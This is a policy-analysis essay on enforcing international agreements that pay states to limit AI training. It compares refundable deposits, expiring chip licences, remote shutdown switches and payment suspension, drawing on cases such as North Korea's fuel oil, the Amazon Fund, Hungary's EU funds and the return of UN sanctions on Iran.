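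A state that accepted a training limit could issue similar certificates and promise to redeem them if it resumed training. This would define the debt clearly and avoid a dispute over its size. But a government that had just broken its promise to limit training might also refuse to redeem the certificates. The payer would be safer if the recipient deposited the money beforehand.

### Deposits

If a third party holds a deposit, nobody has to pursue a violator for payment. *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) shows how this could work for a project that benefits everyone. Each participant first decides whether to pay a deposit. If they all pay, each gets its deposit back only if it makes its agreed contribution. If anyone refuses, those who paid get their deposits back, and everyone decides freely what to contribute.

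Suppose four states can each spend $20 billion on a shared project, and every dollar spent is worth 50 cents to each of them. If all four contribute, each receives benefits of $40 billion and comes out $20 billion ahead. A state that lets the other three pay receives $30 billion and spends nothing, so it gains $10 billion by breaking its promise. Forfeiting a deposit of more than $10 billion would outweigh that gain.

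No state gains by refusing to pay the deposit either. A refusal would cancel the agreement and leave nobody with a reason to contribute, so the refusing state would miss out on a $20 billion gain. The deposit has to exceed what a state gains by cheating, which here is only half the cost of contributing. But if inspectors had just a 50% chance of catching a cheat, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion.

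*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) reports laboratory experiments on a similar scheme. Participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, and the agreement took effect only if enough of them joined. Members then chose whether to contribute, and those who did got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone received a refund and played an ordinary game of voluntary contributions.

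The group achieved almost all of the possible benefit when the agreement required everyone to join, but deposits worked far less well, and in some cases made things worse, when it required only some to join. The four-state example suggests why. If three members were enough, each member would gain a net $10 billion while the state outside would gain $30 billion, so every state would want to be the one outside.

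Deposits are more promising for a two-country agreement than for a global one. The United States and China could agree that neither would be bound until both had paid. If a global agreement among 40 countries required all of them to pay first, one small government could hold it up. If it required only 30 to pay, each country might hope to be among the ten that didn't.

Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, so it matters whether deposits work when the benefits of cooperating are uncertain. *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports later experiments in which they did. Even deposits too small to deter cheating helped, apparently because paying one showed the other participants that a member meant to cooperate. A modest deposit at signing might therefore be useful even if it were worth less than a secret AI programme.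 But participants in a laboratory can trust the experimenter to return their money, and a government may not trust a foreign bank to do the same.

*Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy, 2025) gives two tests for any such penalty. It must be large enough to deter a violation, and others must believe that someone will impose it. Deposits do well on the second test because the holder only has to keep money it already has, but it is less certain that they can be large enough to pass the first.

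Another version keeps the money in a common fund. *Global Refunding and Climate Change* (Gersbach and Winkler, 2012) proposes that countries pay an initial fee into a fund that invests it. The fund would pay back part of its assets over time, giving more to the countries that reduced their emissions most. An AI fund could return money each quarter to every state that kept the limit. Dividing a violator's share among the others would encourage them to report violations, but also to make false accusations.

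### A $10 billion deposit

A deposit matters more as time passes because it stays the same size while the unpaid money shrinks. On the first day of the worked example, a $10 billion deposit would raise the deterred gain only from $30 billion to $35 billion. In the last quarter, it would raise the sum at risk from $3 billion to $13 billion and the deterred gain from $1.5 billion to $6.5 billion.

That would deter the state that loses $10 billion a year by complying, even if violating the limits gave it a new model worth $4 billion on top of the $2.5 billion it would save that quarter. The back-loaded schedule does slightly better, at $7.2 billion, but it makes the recipient wait five years for $12 billion of its compensation. With a deposit, the recipient gets every tranche on time.

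A deposit can also deter the leading country, whereas paying a follower weakens the leader's own reason to comply. If both countries pay deposits, each gets its money back by complying. If each deposited 1 unit in Gan's model, the detection probability needed to deter either country would fall from 31.8% to 21.9% (the calculation is not Gan's own). Paying the follower from an outside fund would deter the follower equally but would not deter the leader.

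However, if a government values cooperating instead of racing at $1 trillion, that deposit would have to be two-thirds as much, or about $670 billion. China, with more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, might be able to raise that, but it is very unlikely to leave it in a foreign account after Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

A deposit of $10 billion is about 0.3% of China's reserves, but more than the total reserves of many poorer countries. The cost depends mainly on interest. If a government has to borrow the money at 9% and the deposit earns 4%, it loses $500 million a year, or $2.5 billion over five years. The government would probably ask the payer to cover this.

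A poorer recipient could build up the deposit gradually by leaving $500 million of each quarterly tranche in the account, which would hold $10 billion after 20 quarters. But this has the same deterrent effect as paying part of each tranche at the end, and the account would hold very little in the early years. The payer also gets no deterrence beyond what it pays for, because it supplies all the money at risk, whereas a true deposit adds the recipient's own money.

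Iran's experience under the 1981 settlement suggests that a deposit may also need topping up. Of the money released that year, $1 billion went into a security account to pay American claims against Iran. Iran agreed to add money whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The initial deposit worked, but Iran eventually stopped topping up the account, and in 2000 the tribunal that heard the claims found that Iran had broken its obligation.

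False alarms would be more expensive with a deposit. At a 2% false-alarm rate per quarter, a complying recipient would lose an average of $3.3 billion of its $10 billion deposit over five years. A second, independent check could cut that to about $0.4 billion. The certifier could stop a tranche on one well-supported alarm but require a second investigation before taking the deposit.

The parties also have to decide who gets a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the payer, the payer has a $10 billion incentive to accuse the recipient of a violation. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson compared such guarantees to the hostages that kings once exchanged, and observed that the best hostage is precious to the side that gives it but of little value to the side that holds it. By this logic, the money could go to something neither side especially wants to fund, such as a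 distant public health programme. A computer chip that stops working after a violation might be an even better guarantee, because a disabled chip is of no use to the payer.

### Chip licences that expire

Some researchers propose building AI chips that need regular permission to keep working. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a simple version called offline licensing, meant to make stolen or smuggled chips useless. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a digital key that unlocks a set amount of computation. After performing that amount, the chip would shut down or slow down until the operator obtained a new key.

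A country that uses such chips has, in effect, put up its data centres as a deposit. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, a million of them cost $31 billion. Permanently losing the use of those chips would hurt the country more than losing a $10 billion deposit, and it would also lose whatever it could have earned from their permitted uses. The country would not have to move any money abroad to provide this deposit.

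Unlike a fine, an expired licence also hinders further training. Ansari describes a version in which a chip without a licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would then need more than seven months to reach MIRI's ceiling, instead of about two days. However, a licence that limits only the amount of computation does not prevent its holder from using that computation for forbidden training. A three-month licence for those 10,000 chips would cover about 39 training runs of 10^24 FLOP each. Inspectors would still have to detect a violation before anyone could refuse to renew the licence.

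*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that licensing would work even in data centres with no internet connection, because people could carry new keys in by hand. It warns that someone might forge licences. Engineers could add licensing to chips more quickly through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, but protections built into the hardware would be harder to defeat. Ansari describes a design that spreads thousands of small blocks across a chip, each of which disables part of the chip when its permission expires. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Nobody has built such a chip for this purpose, and replacing the chips already in use would take years. A state could also use older or hidden chips that need no licence.

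Licences make a recipient more vulnerable to the payer. A default on a tranche costs the recipient $3 billion, but a payer that controls the licences could shut down the recipient's data centres over an unrelated quarrel. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disabling, since many states will refuse to give anyone such leverage.

Several governments could share control over renewals. If all of them had to approve each renewal, any one of them could shut the chips down. If they all had to agree to refuse one, a violator's ally could block the refusal. A majority rule avoids both problems but would probably not satisfy a country with few allies. Ansari notes that nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

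### Plan A's switches

Plan A gives each rival power over the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chips in those data centres would eventually have cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. According to *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would need encrypted "continue" messages from China. China would put its own in Canada and depend on messages from the United States. If one country broke the agreement, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the data centres.

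According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, this would apply only to computing power added after the deal, and both countries would keep what they already had. The aim is that if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed would be no faster than if there had never been an agreement.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long if a secret project were using the huge stock of chips that Plan A allows. The violator might also have disabled the switches or prepared to defend its buildings. Above all, the other country might decide not to act. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, which China could avoid by joining the race instead.

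The penalty would also be unequal. By Forethought's figures, China would have about half as much computing power as the United States in 2040 under Plan A. If both lost everything added since the deal, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American violation. Keeping a forfeited cash deposit would not hurt China, so a threat to do so would be easier to believe, although the sum would be tiny compared with the loss of a country's data centres.

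*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, objects that Plan A has no agreed procedure for settling disputes before one country destroys the other's computers. Governments would also worry that a rival might use its switches for other reasons. China might calculate that its economy depended less on AI chips than America's, so it would come out ahead if both lost them. A member of AI Futures Project replied that even a loosely structured agreement would improve on the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better.

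Expiring licences could provide some of the missing steps. After a small violation, the other country might refuse to renew a tenth of the violator's licences until inspectors were satisfied, and extend the refusal only if the violation continued. Slowing some chips for a month would harm both economies much less than destroying all the data centres, so a government might be more willing to do it.

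Forethought suggests making the threat believable another way, by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically if they detect a violation. This would remove the temptation to hesitate, but a false alarm would be disastrous. Even a 0.2% chance of a false alarm each quarter would mean about a 4% chance of destroying a compliant country's data centres within five years. Automatic enforcement is far safer with licences, because the issuer can renew them the next day if the alarm was false.

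## Suspending payments after a violation

The simplest penalty for a violation is to stop paying. This needs no court, neutral bank or special chips. But the recipient accepted the training limit because of the money, so it may respond by openly exceeding the limit. A payer that foresees this may keep paying after a violation, and a recipient that expects the payments to continue has little reason to fear being caught.

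### Four responses

Suppose the certifier confirms a violation two years into the worked example, when the payer has released eight tranches and still owes 12, or $36 billion. The payer could respond in any of these ways:

- It could make a partial reduction, paying perhaps $2 billion of the next $3 billion tranche while the agreement carries on.
- It could suspend payment, releasing nothing until the certifier finds that the recipient is complying again.
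- It could terminate the agreement. It would then never owe the $36 billion, but the recipient would no longer owe any restraint.
- It could reimpose sanctions that it lifted when the recipient signed, such as export controls on AI chips.

The cost of a suspension depends on whether the recipient eventually gets the withheld money. If the payer holds back two tranches and never pays them, the recipient loses $6 billion. If it pays both when the suspension ends, the recipient loses only the interest, about $90 million at 4% a year. A contract that says only that payments "may be suspended" does not specify whether the withheld money will be paid later.

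### The legal basis

A clause in the agreement is the safest basis for suspension. In the worked example, each tranche becomes due only after a clean report, so a payer that withholds a tranche after a bad report does not break the agreement. The clause should state how long a suspension can last, who can lift it, and whether the recipient must keep to the training limit in the meantime. If it leaves out that last term, the recipient can argue that it never agreed to keep to the limit without pay.

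Without such a clause, the payer would have to rely on general treaty law. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend or terminate a treaty after another party's "material breach", defined as repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Under MIRI's ceiling, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would surely be a material breach, but a run that exceeded the ceiling by 10% because an engineer miscounted probably would not.

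If the treaty has only two parties, the injured one can act alone. In a larger treaty, all the other parties together can suspend or terminate it, and a state specially affected by the breach can suspend it towards the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. The drafters wrote this last rule with disarmament treaties in mind, and it fits a training limit too. But it would allow every other member to resume training, which is much more dangerous than withholding $3 billion.

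Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes suspension slow. A party must notify the others and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. The United States has never ratified the Convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

An injured state can also take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that become lawful as a response to another state's illegal act. For example, the payer might freeze money it owes the recipient under a different agreement. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate, as reversible as possible, and meant to restore compliance rather than punish the violator. The payer must first ask the recipient to stop the violation. If the certifier was wrong about the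 violation, the payer has itself broken the law. The members of an outside fund may not count as injured states, and lawyers disagree about whether anyone else can take countermeasures.

The International Court of Justice applied these rules in 1997 to a dam project on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river into a canal on its own territory. The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate. It also found that Hungary had tried to terminate the treaty too early, in May 1992, because Czechoslovakia did not divert the river until October. By the same reasoning, a payer that discovers an undeclared data centre under construction might have to wait until training begins before suspending payments, unless the agreement makes the construction itself a violation.

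Governments often avoid these rules by not signing a treaty. American officials treated the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea and the 2015 agreement with Iran as political commitments, which a government could abandon without breaching a treaty.

### Why a payer may not carry out the threat

Withholding a payment saves the payer money, but it may also lead the recipient to leave an agreement that benefits the payer. Suppose each quarter of the recipient's restraint is worth $8 billion to the payer, which pays $3 billion for it. With 12 quarters left, the payer expects to gain another $60 billion from the agreement. Withholding one quarter's payment saves $3 billion, so if this raises the chance that the recipient leaves by more than five percentage points, the payer expects to lose more than it saves.

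The recipient would lose much less from a collapse. After the $10 billion a year that compliance costs it, it gains only $0.5 billion a quarter, or $6 billion over the remaining three years. Both sides know that a collapse would hurt the payer ten times as much. If the recipient thinks there is only a 50% chance that the payer will act on a confirmed violation, the remaining $36 billion deters violations worth up to $9 billion, instead of $18 billion.

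Even if the payer suspends payment, both sides may soon want to renegotiate, because each would gain from returning to the agreement. The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin studied this problem in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). A punishment survives renegotiation only if the side imposing it does at least as well by carrying it out as by forgiving the violator.

A suspension can pass this test if the recipient has to return to the limit and keep to it unpaid for a while. The payer then gets restraint worth $8 billion each quarter without paying, so it has no reason to resume payments early. The recipient accepts this because paid quarters will follow. Two unpaid quarters would cost it $5 billion, which is all it would gain from the ten paid quarters after them, so it would do better to leave if the payer demanded a third.

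This recipient would therefore accept a penalty of at most two tranches, or $6 billion, although the payer is threatening to withhold $36 billion. If q is 0.5, losing $6 billion deters only violations worth up to $3 billion. Under the back-loaded schedule, which keeps $12 billion for the end, the same recipient would accept four unpaid quarters.

### Evidence from aid

For decades, aid donors have had to decide whether to suspend payments when recipients break the conditions, and they have often kept paying. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work*, examined about 200 structural adjustment programmes, in which governments received money in return for economic reforms. The share of the promised money that donors paid out was unrelated to whether the recipient had reformed.

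His explanation is that donors decide how much each country will get before they decide whether to release it. Once an agency has committed money to one country, it usually has no other use for it, so it gains nothing by withholding the money. Staff also have to spend their budgets. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, cites research on Sweden's aid agency, where many country departments made as much as 40% of the year's payments in the last two months of the budget cycle. He calls his own evidence preliminary, and the lack of a correlation does not show why any particular donor kept paying.

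Svensson proposes committing one sum to a group of countries and dividing it according to how well each performs. Withholding money from one country would then leave more for the others, who would object if the donor forgave a violator. An AI fund with ten recipients could similarly divide forfeited tranches among the other recipients. If there were only one recipient, nobody else could claim the money, and if there were two, they could agree not to accuse each other.

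The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and pays out the loans in installments. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) uses monthly data on 53 countries from 1990 to 2000 to study how long the IMF cut off borrowers that missed their targets. The IMF usually stopped payments automatically, without discussion by its board. The board had to approve any resumption, and politics mattered more than economics in that decision. Falling central bank reserves helped predict when a suspension would start, but not how long it would last.

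Countries with ties to powerful states had shorter suspensions. Stone's best estimate is that countries receiving the least American aid went almost 24 months without IMF money, while those receiving the most went less than six. His estimate of the difference is imprecise, but he is 95% confident that it was at least 4.7 months. He also estimates that membership in the currency zone France backs in its former African colonies shortened a suspension by almost 17 months. The size of a country's stake in the IMF made no difference.

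These countries also broke their conditions more often, as one would expect if they had less to fear. With 95% confidence, a country that received no American aid stayed in good standing at least nine months longer than Egypt did at the height of its aid. The largest differences depend heavily on Egypt, which received an average of about $2 billion a year from the United States in the early 1990s, compared with a mean of $32 million across the sample. A more typical difference in aid changed the length of a suspension by anywhere from less than one month to 3.5 months. Aid may also go to governments that would have behaved differently anyway, although aid from France or Britain showed no such pattern.

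A recipient of AI compensation would probably resemble Egypt. A country would be paid $60 billion only if its restraint mattered, and the more its restraint matters, the more reluctant the payer will be to provoke it. Stone concludes that the IMF needs more independence from the governments that fund it. In an AI agreement, the power to lift a suspension therefore needs as much protection from political pressure as the power to start one.

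### North Korea's fuel oil

Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, an international consortium led by the United States would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. The consortium would also deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

In October 2002, American officials confronted North Korea over a secret programme to enrich uranium, which offered another route to a bomb. They said North Korean officials admitted to the programme, but North Korea later denied making the admission. In November the consortium suspended oil deliveries from December onwards. North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its frozen reactor. By the end of the month it had removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It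 then extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods that had been under seal for years, and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

The suspension probably affected when North Korea left the freeze more than whether it wanted a bomb. North Korea cited the loss of the oil as its reason for leaving, but its enrichment programme had begun years earlier, while the oil was still arriving, so the payments had not secured full compliance. Relations were also worsening for other reasons. The new reactors were years behind schedule, and President Bush had named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

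The consortium used a single payment, oil, to reward North Korea both for a freeze that inspectors could see and for not cheating where they could not. North Korea was keeping the freeze but apparently cheating elsewhere. When the oil stopped because of the cheating, the inspected freeze ended too. An AI agreement could divide each $3 billion tranche, with perhaps $1 billion for keeping declared data centres open to inspectors and $2 billion for doing no forbidden runs. After a secret run elsewhere, the payer could stop the $2 billion, and the remaining $1 billion would still give the recipient a reason to keep the inspectors.

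### The Amazon Fund

Norway and Germany have paid Brazil for reducing deforestation. The payments go through the Amazon Fund, which Brazil's national development bank has managed since 2008. Norway gave about $1.2 billion. In 2019, while deforestation was rising, President Jair Bolsonaro's government dissolved the committees that governed the fund. Norway responded in August by withholding a payment of about $33 million. The fund approved no new projects until 2023, although it still held roughly $600 million.

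Annual deforestation rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year to July 2018 to 13,000 three years later. Bolsonaro showed no sign of wanting the money back, and told Norway to use it to reforest Germany. His successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, revived the fund on his first day in office, 1 January 2023, and Norway resumed its support. Deforestation fell to about 9,000 square kilometres that year and 6,300 the next.

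The suspension probably explains very little of the change in deforestation. Deforestation had started to rise before Norway acted, because Bolsonaro had weakened enforcement and encouraged farming and mining in the forest. It fell after voters elected a president who wanted to protect the forest. The $33 million Norway withheld was also trivial for Brazil, which had an economy of nearly $2 trillion.

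The freeze may even have done some harm, because the fund had paid for fire brigades and patrols against illegal logging. An AI agreement could repeat this mistake if the recipient's compensation also paid for inspections. Suspending payments would then weaken inspections when the payer most needed them, so the payer should fund inspections from a separate account.

### Hungary's EU money

The European Union (EU) had far more money at stake in Hungary. In 2022 it found that weak controls on corruption and public contracts put its budget at risk, and it froze 55% of the money promised under three regional programmes, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026). Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* gives the frozen amount as €6.3 billion. The EU withheld other funds over concerns that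 included the independence of the courts.

In December 2023 the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that Hungary had reformed its courts enough to receive about €10.2 billion. EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which required unanimity. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had threatened to block the decision, but he left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to it. The Commission maintained that the reforms alone justified releasing the money, but the European Parliament was unconvinced and sued the Commission in March 2024.

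Hungary had passed real judicial reforms, so the money did influence its laws. The timing still suggests that the Ukraine vote mattered. If the EU was buying Orbán's cooperation, it got only part of it, because within hours he blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. A state bound by an AI training limit would also have votes, bases and trade that the payer cared about, and could offer any of them in exchange for a lenient finding.

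Most of the remaining money stayed frozen until voters removed Orbán in April 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, reached a deal with the Commission by the end of May. It was worth more than €16 billion, including €2.2 billion held back until his government took further steps (Fakti.bg, *Historic day for Hungary*). Antena 3 reports that Hungary had to meet 27 major targets and more than 100 others. These included joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join (Los Angeles Times, *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms*, 2026). Magyar denied that the deal was connected to the next stage of Ukraine's membership talks (Pala, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*, 2026).

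The EU ended its anti-corruption curbs on funding for Hungary on 13 October, freeing €4.2 billion (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). Antena 3 had reported in September that another €2 billion remained blocked over asylum, child protection and academic freedom. Hungary promised to resolve those issues by the end of the year. The Commission was still assessing Hungary's request for €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund.

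The suspension may have helped to change Hungary's government. Magyar had campaigned on getting the money back, and the economy was stagnating without it, although voters had many other reasons to be tired of Orbán after 16 years. But this is a slow way to restore compliance, because a breakout takes far less time than the three and a half years spent waiting for an election.

EU rules also cancel regional funding that a country does not use in time, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024. Delay therefore cost Hungary money without anyone having to decide on a new penalty. An AI agreement could similarly cancel each suspended tranche after, say, a year.

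### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included the best-known attempt to make a penalty automatic. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the agreement could notify it of serious violations. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of a veto, so Russia or China could not use one to block their return.

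Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before their power to do so expired. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

Iran recalled its ambassadors from the three countries. In November it abandoned its September arrangement with the IAEA for resuming inspections. Russia and China refused to recognise the sanctions. The United States and Iran were at war by the end of February 2026, and in June they signed the memorandum to end the war.

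The return of sanctions may have ended the IAEA's new arrangement, but most of the damage had happened earlier. Iran had been exceeding the limits since 2019, following the American withdrawal. Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and all the inspectors had left by early July. American sanctions already kept most foreign companies away, and China, the main buyer of Iranian oil, rejected the restored sanctions. It would be hard to show that the restored sanctions caused the war or the memorandum.

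The penalty was automatic once triggered, but a government had to decide to trigger it. The Europeans hesitated for six years because they hoped to save the agreement, and they acted only when they were about to lose the option. They also knew that Iran might stop complying, because it had stated in the agreement that it would treat renewed sanctions as grounds to do so.

The United States tried to use the same mechanism in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement, and almost the entire Security Council rejected its claim that it was still a participant. An AI agreement should specify whether a payer that has stopped paying can accuse the recipient of a violation.

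### Automatic or discretionary, gradual or complete

Automatic suspension makes the threat more credible because the payer cannot choose to forgive a violation. It also spares the payer from accusing a powerful state. But no rule can cover every situation, and a false alarm could stop $3 billion in payments before anyone has checked the alarm. Letting the payer decide whether to suspend avoids such mistakes but risks the delays and favours seen in the Iranian and African cases.

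Automatic and discretionary suspension can be combined. The contract could stop a payment automatically after a defined finding and list the conditions for restarting it, such as access to a particular building or a full account of missing chips. A council with limited power to overrule the certifier could handle exceptions. Negotiators have to agree on the restart conditions before they know who will violate the limit, because afterwards a recipient with influence will try to soften them.

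How much to withhold is a separate choice. Elinor Ostrom, who studied villages that shared fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, found in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that the arrangements that lasted usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated ones more heavily. A light penalty keeps someone who made a mistake inside the system. However, those villages could survive one stolen turn at the irrigation canal, whereas a single serious violation of a training limit might be enough to cause the harm the limit is meant to prevent.

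In a small overrun, a company might plan to stop at the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but reach 1.3 × 10^24 because its engineers underestimated the run. If the government reports it and the penalty is $1 billion for each 10^24 FLOP over the ceiling, the payer would automatically deduct $300 million from the $3 billion payment and release the rest. Withholding the full $3 billion would give the government a reason to conceal the next mistake. If a council had to decide the penalty, it might spend months on a case that could be settled in a day with a simple calculation.

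A disputed finding is harder to handle, for example when inspectors cannot explain a month of activity in a data centre and the recipient says it was secret but permitted military work. The alarm may well be false, so cancelling the payment permanently would be premature. But if the payer released the tranche as usual, the recipient would have no reason to explain the activity.

The bank could hold the $3 billion for up to 90 days while a second team investigates. If the alarm proved false, the payer would release the money with interest, about $30 million at 4%. If the recipient refused the team access to the site, it would lose the tranche even if nobody had found that it trained a forbidden model. The suspension would be automatic, and people would use their judgement only in the investigation. A partial reduction would work poorly because it would punish an innocent recipient and let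 a guilty one keep most of the money.

Suppose that inspectors confirm a covert run of 10^26 FLOP in a hidden data centre with 100,000 H100s. With the chips running at half their peak speed, the run would have taken about 23 days, less than the 30 days that the Security Council had to vote on Iran. Deducting a tenth of a tranche would be far too lenient, so the suspension should cover all the money that the recipient receives for not training. It also has to be automatic, because the payer might be more tempted to forgive this violation than any other. The recipient may now have a powerful model and could use the same chips to train another.

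Returning to compliance would also be difficult to define. Inspectors can seal the hidden chips, but they could not confirm that the recipient had destroyed the model, because anyone can copy its weights onto a few drives. Before paying for restraint again, the payer could require the recipient to hand over the chips and the records of the run and to go several quarters without payment for restraint. In the meantime, it could continue paying the $1 billion a quarter for access to the other data centres. Without that money, the recipient would have less reason to keep inspectors at its remaining chips, though voters may hate paying anything to a government that has just cheated them.

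## Whether recipients can demand more by threatening to resume training

A recipient that has kept the limit for two years could announce that $12 billion a year is no longer enough, and that it will resume training next quarter unless the payer offers $15 billion. The announcement itself would violate nothing. Whether the payer has to take it seriously depends on four premises:

- The recipient can still train beyond the limit.
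- Doing so would hurt the payer.
- The threat is believable, because the recipient would do better by carrying it out than by backing down.
- The payer cannot bind itself to refuse.

If all of these are true, the recipient has leverage, and the payment needed to keep it from resuming training may rise each time the two sides meet. Otherwise, the payer can safely refuse to pay more.

### When the threat is believable

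Suppose that openly resuming training would be worth $8 billion a year to the recipient, after allowing for how other states would respond. Compliance pays $12 billion a year, so carrying out the threat would cost the recipient $4 billion a year. The payer can work this out too, so it has no reason to give in to the demand for more.

That may change if the value of resuming grows. At 25% a year, it would reach $10 billion after one year and $12.5 billion after two, and from then on the recipient would gain by leaving. Some growth is likely, because in Gan's model, the longer a pause lasts, the faster a follower can catch up with the leader.

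Even then, the recipient can't get whatever it asks for. At the two-year mark it would be better off accepting $12.6 billion than resuming, so its demand for $15 billion is still partly a bluff. If the payer raised the payment each year just enough to match the value of resuming, it would pay $12.5 billion in the third year, $15.6 billion in the fourth and $19.5 billion in the fifth. The five-year total would rise from $60 billion to about $71.7 billion.

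The back-loaded schedule would make the threat believable sooner. It pays $9.6 billion a year plus a final $12 billion, and the value of resuming training passes $9.6 billion after about ten months. Under the even schedule, which pays $12 billion a year, the value of resuming takes 22 months to pass the annual payment. The final payment is too small and too distant to keep the recipient in the agreement. By leaving after the first year, the recipient could gain $57.7 billion over the last four years, compared with $50.4 billion if it stayed. Holding money back therefore helps deter secret cheating near the end, but it gives a recipient with growing opportunities a reason to quit earlier.

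If the $12 billion were unconditional, the recipient would get $20 billion a year by resuming training and only $12 billion by complying, so its threat would be believable from the first day. A conditional payment weakens the threat because the recipient would have to give up $12 billion a year to carry it out.

The recipient's leverage comes mainly from the chips and engineers it has kept. A state with enough of them could demand money even without a contract, and a contract would not enable a state that lacked them to threaten anyone. Payments do add some leverage, because once one state receives $12 billion a year for restraint, every other state with large data centres knows that somebody is willing to pay, and roughly how much.

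### Enough capability, but not too much

More capability does not always mean more leverage. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) studies governments that used the possibility of building nuclear weapons to win concessions from Washington. Japan, for example, threatened to keep its civil nuclear programme free of restrictions while it pressed for the return of Okinawa. South Korea sought the means to make plutonium in the early 1970s because it wanted American troops to stay.

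Such a government has to convince Washington that it will go ahead if refused and stop if paid. As it gets closer to a bomb, its threat becomes more believable and its promise to stop becomes less so. Volpe concludes that a country bargains best from a "sweet spot" partway to a bomb, which in his cases was the point where it could produce the material for one. He also notes that some threats failed to persuade Washington or provoked a damaging backlash.

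A country with a few thousand AI chips would be below any such sweet spot, because its threat would worry nobody. One with a million chips, good engineers and no leading model might be close to it, because it could plausibly start a large training run and inspectors could later confirm that the chips were idle again. A country about to finish a dangerous model would find it much harder to sell a promise to stop, since it could take the money and keep a copy of the model's weights.

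Resuming training might also provoke an attack. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which helped to develop the MIRI proposal, wants the coalition to act against any state that is credibly moving towards superintelligence. The coalition would begin with sanctions, then move on to cyber operations, and finally seize or disable the hardware. If a recipient expects this, resuming is worth less to it than $8 billion a year, and the payer can hold out for longer.

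The payer would pay no more than the recipient's restraint is worth to it. If a year of restraint is worth $32 billion, as in the earlier example of $8 billion a quarter, the payer would rather let the recipient leave than pay more. A payer that says publicly that further training could end human life practically admits that its limit is much higher. A recipient with the same fear could hardly make a credible threat to resume, because resuming would endanger it too. A government that seems less afraid than the payer has the strongest bargaining position, so governments have a reason to hide their fear.

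### Threats made in small steps

So far we have assumed that the recipient can only comply or leave. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) shows how much changes when it can do something in between. In the paper's model, a potential aggressor demands money from a weaker country by threatening war, and neither side can commit to keeping a promise.

In the simplest version, the aggressor can either keep the peace or start a full war. If war would leave it worse off, it gets nothing, because nobody believes the threat. If it would gain from war, it gets payments worth exactly that gain.

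Schwarz and Sonin also show that a steady stream of payments keeps the peace better than a lump sum. An aggressor that has just received a lump sum can keep it and repeat the demand the next day, but one that receives a stream always has future payments to lose. Quarterly tranches are a stream, but an uneven one. A recipient that leaves the day before a payment forfeits up to $3 billion that it has nearly earned, so recipients would tend to make demands just after a payment, when leaving would forfeit nothing they have already earned.

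Daily payments would remove that pattern. The certifier could not check for secret training runs every day, but everybody can see whether a country has openly resumed training or shut out the inspectors. The parties could therefore pay the quarterly $1 billion for access in daily installments of about $11 million, and keep the rest of the compensation in quarterly tranches that depend on a clean report.

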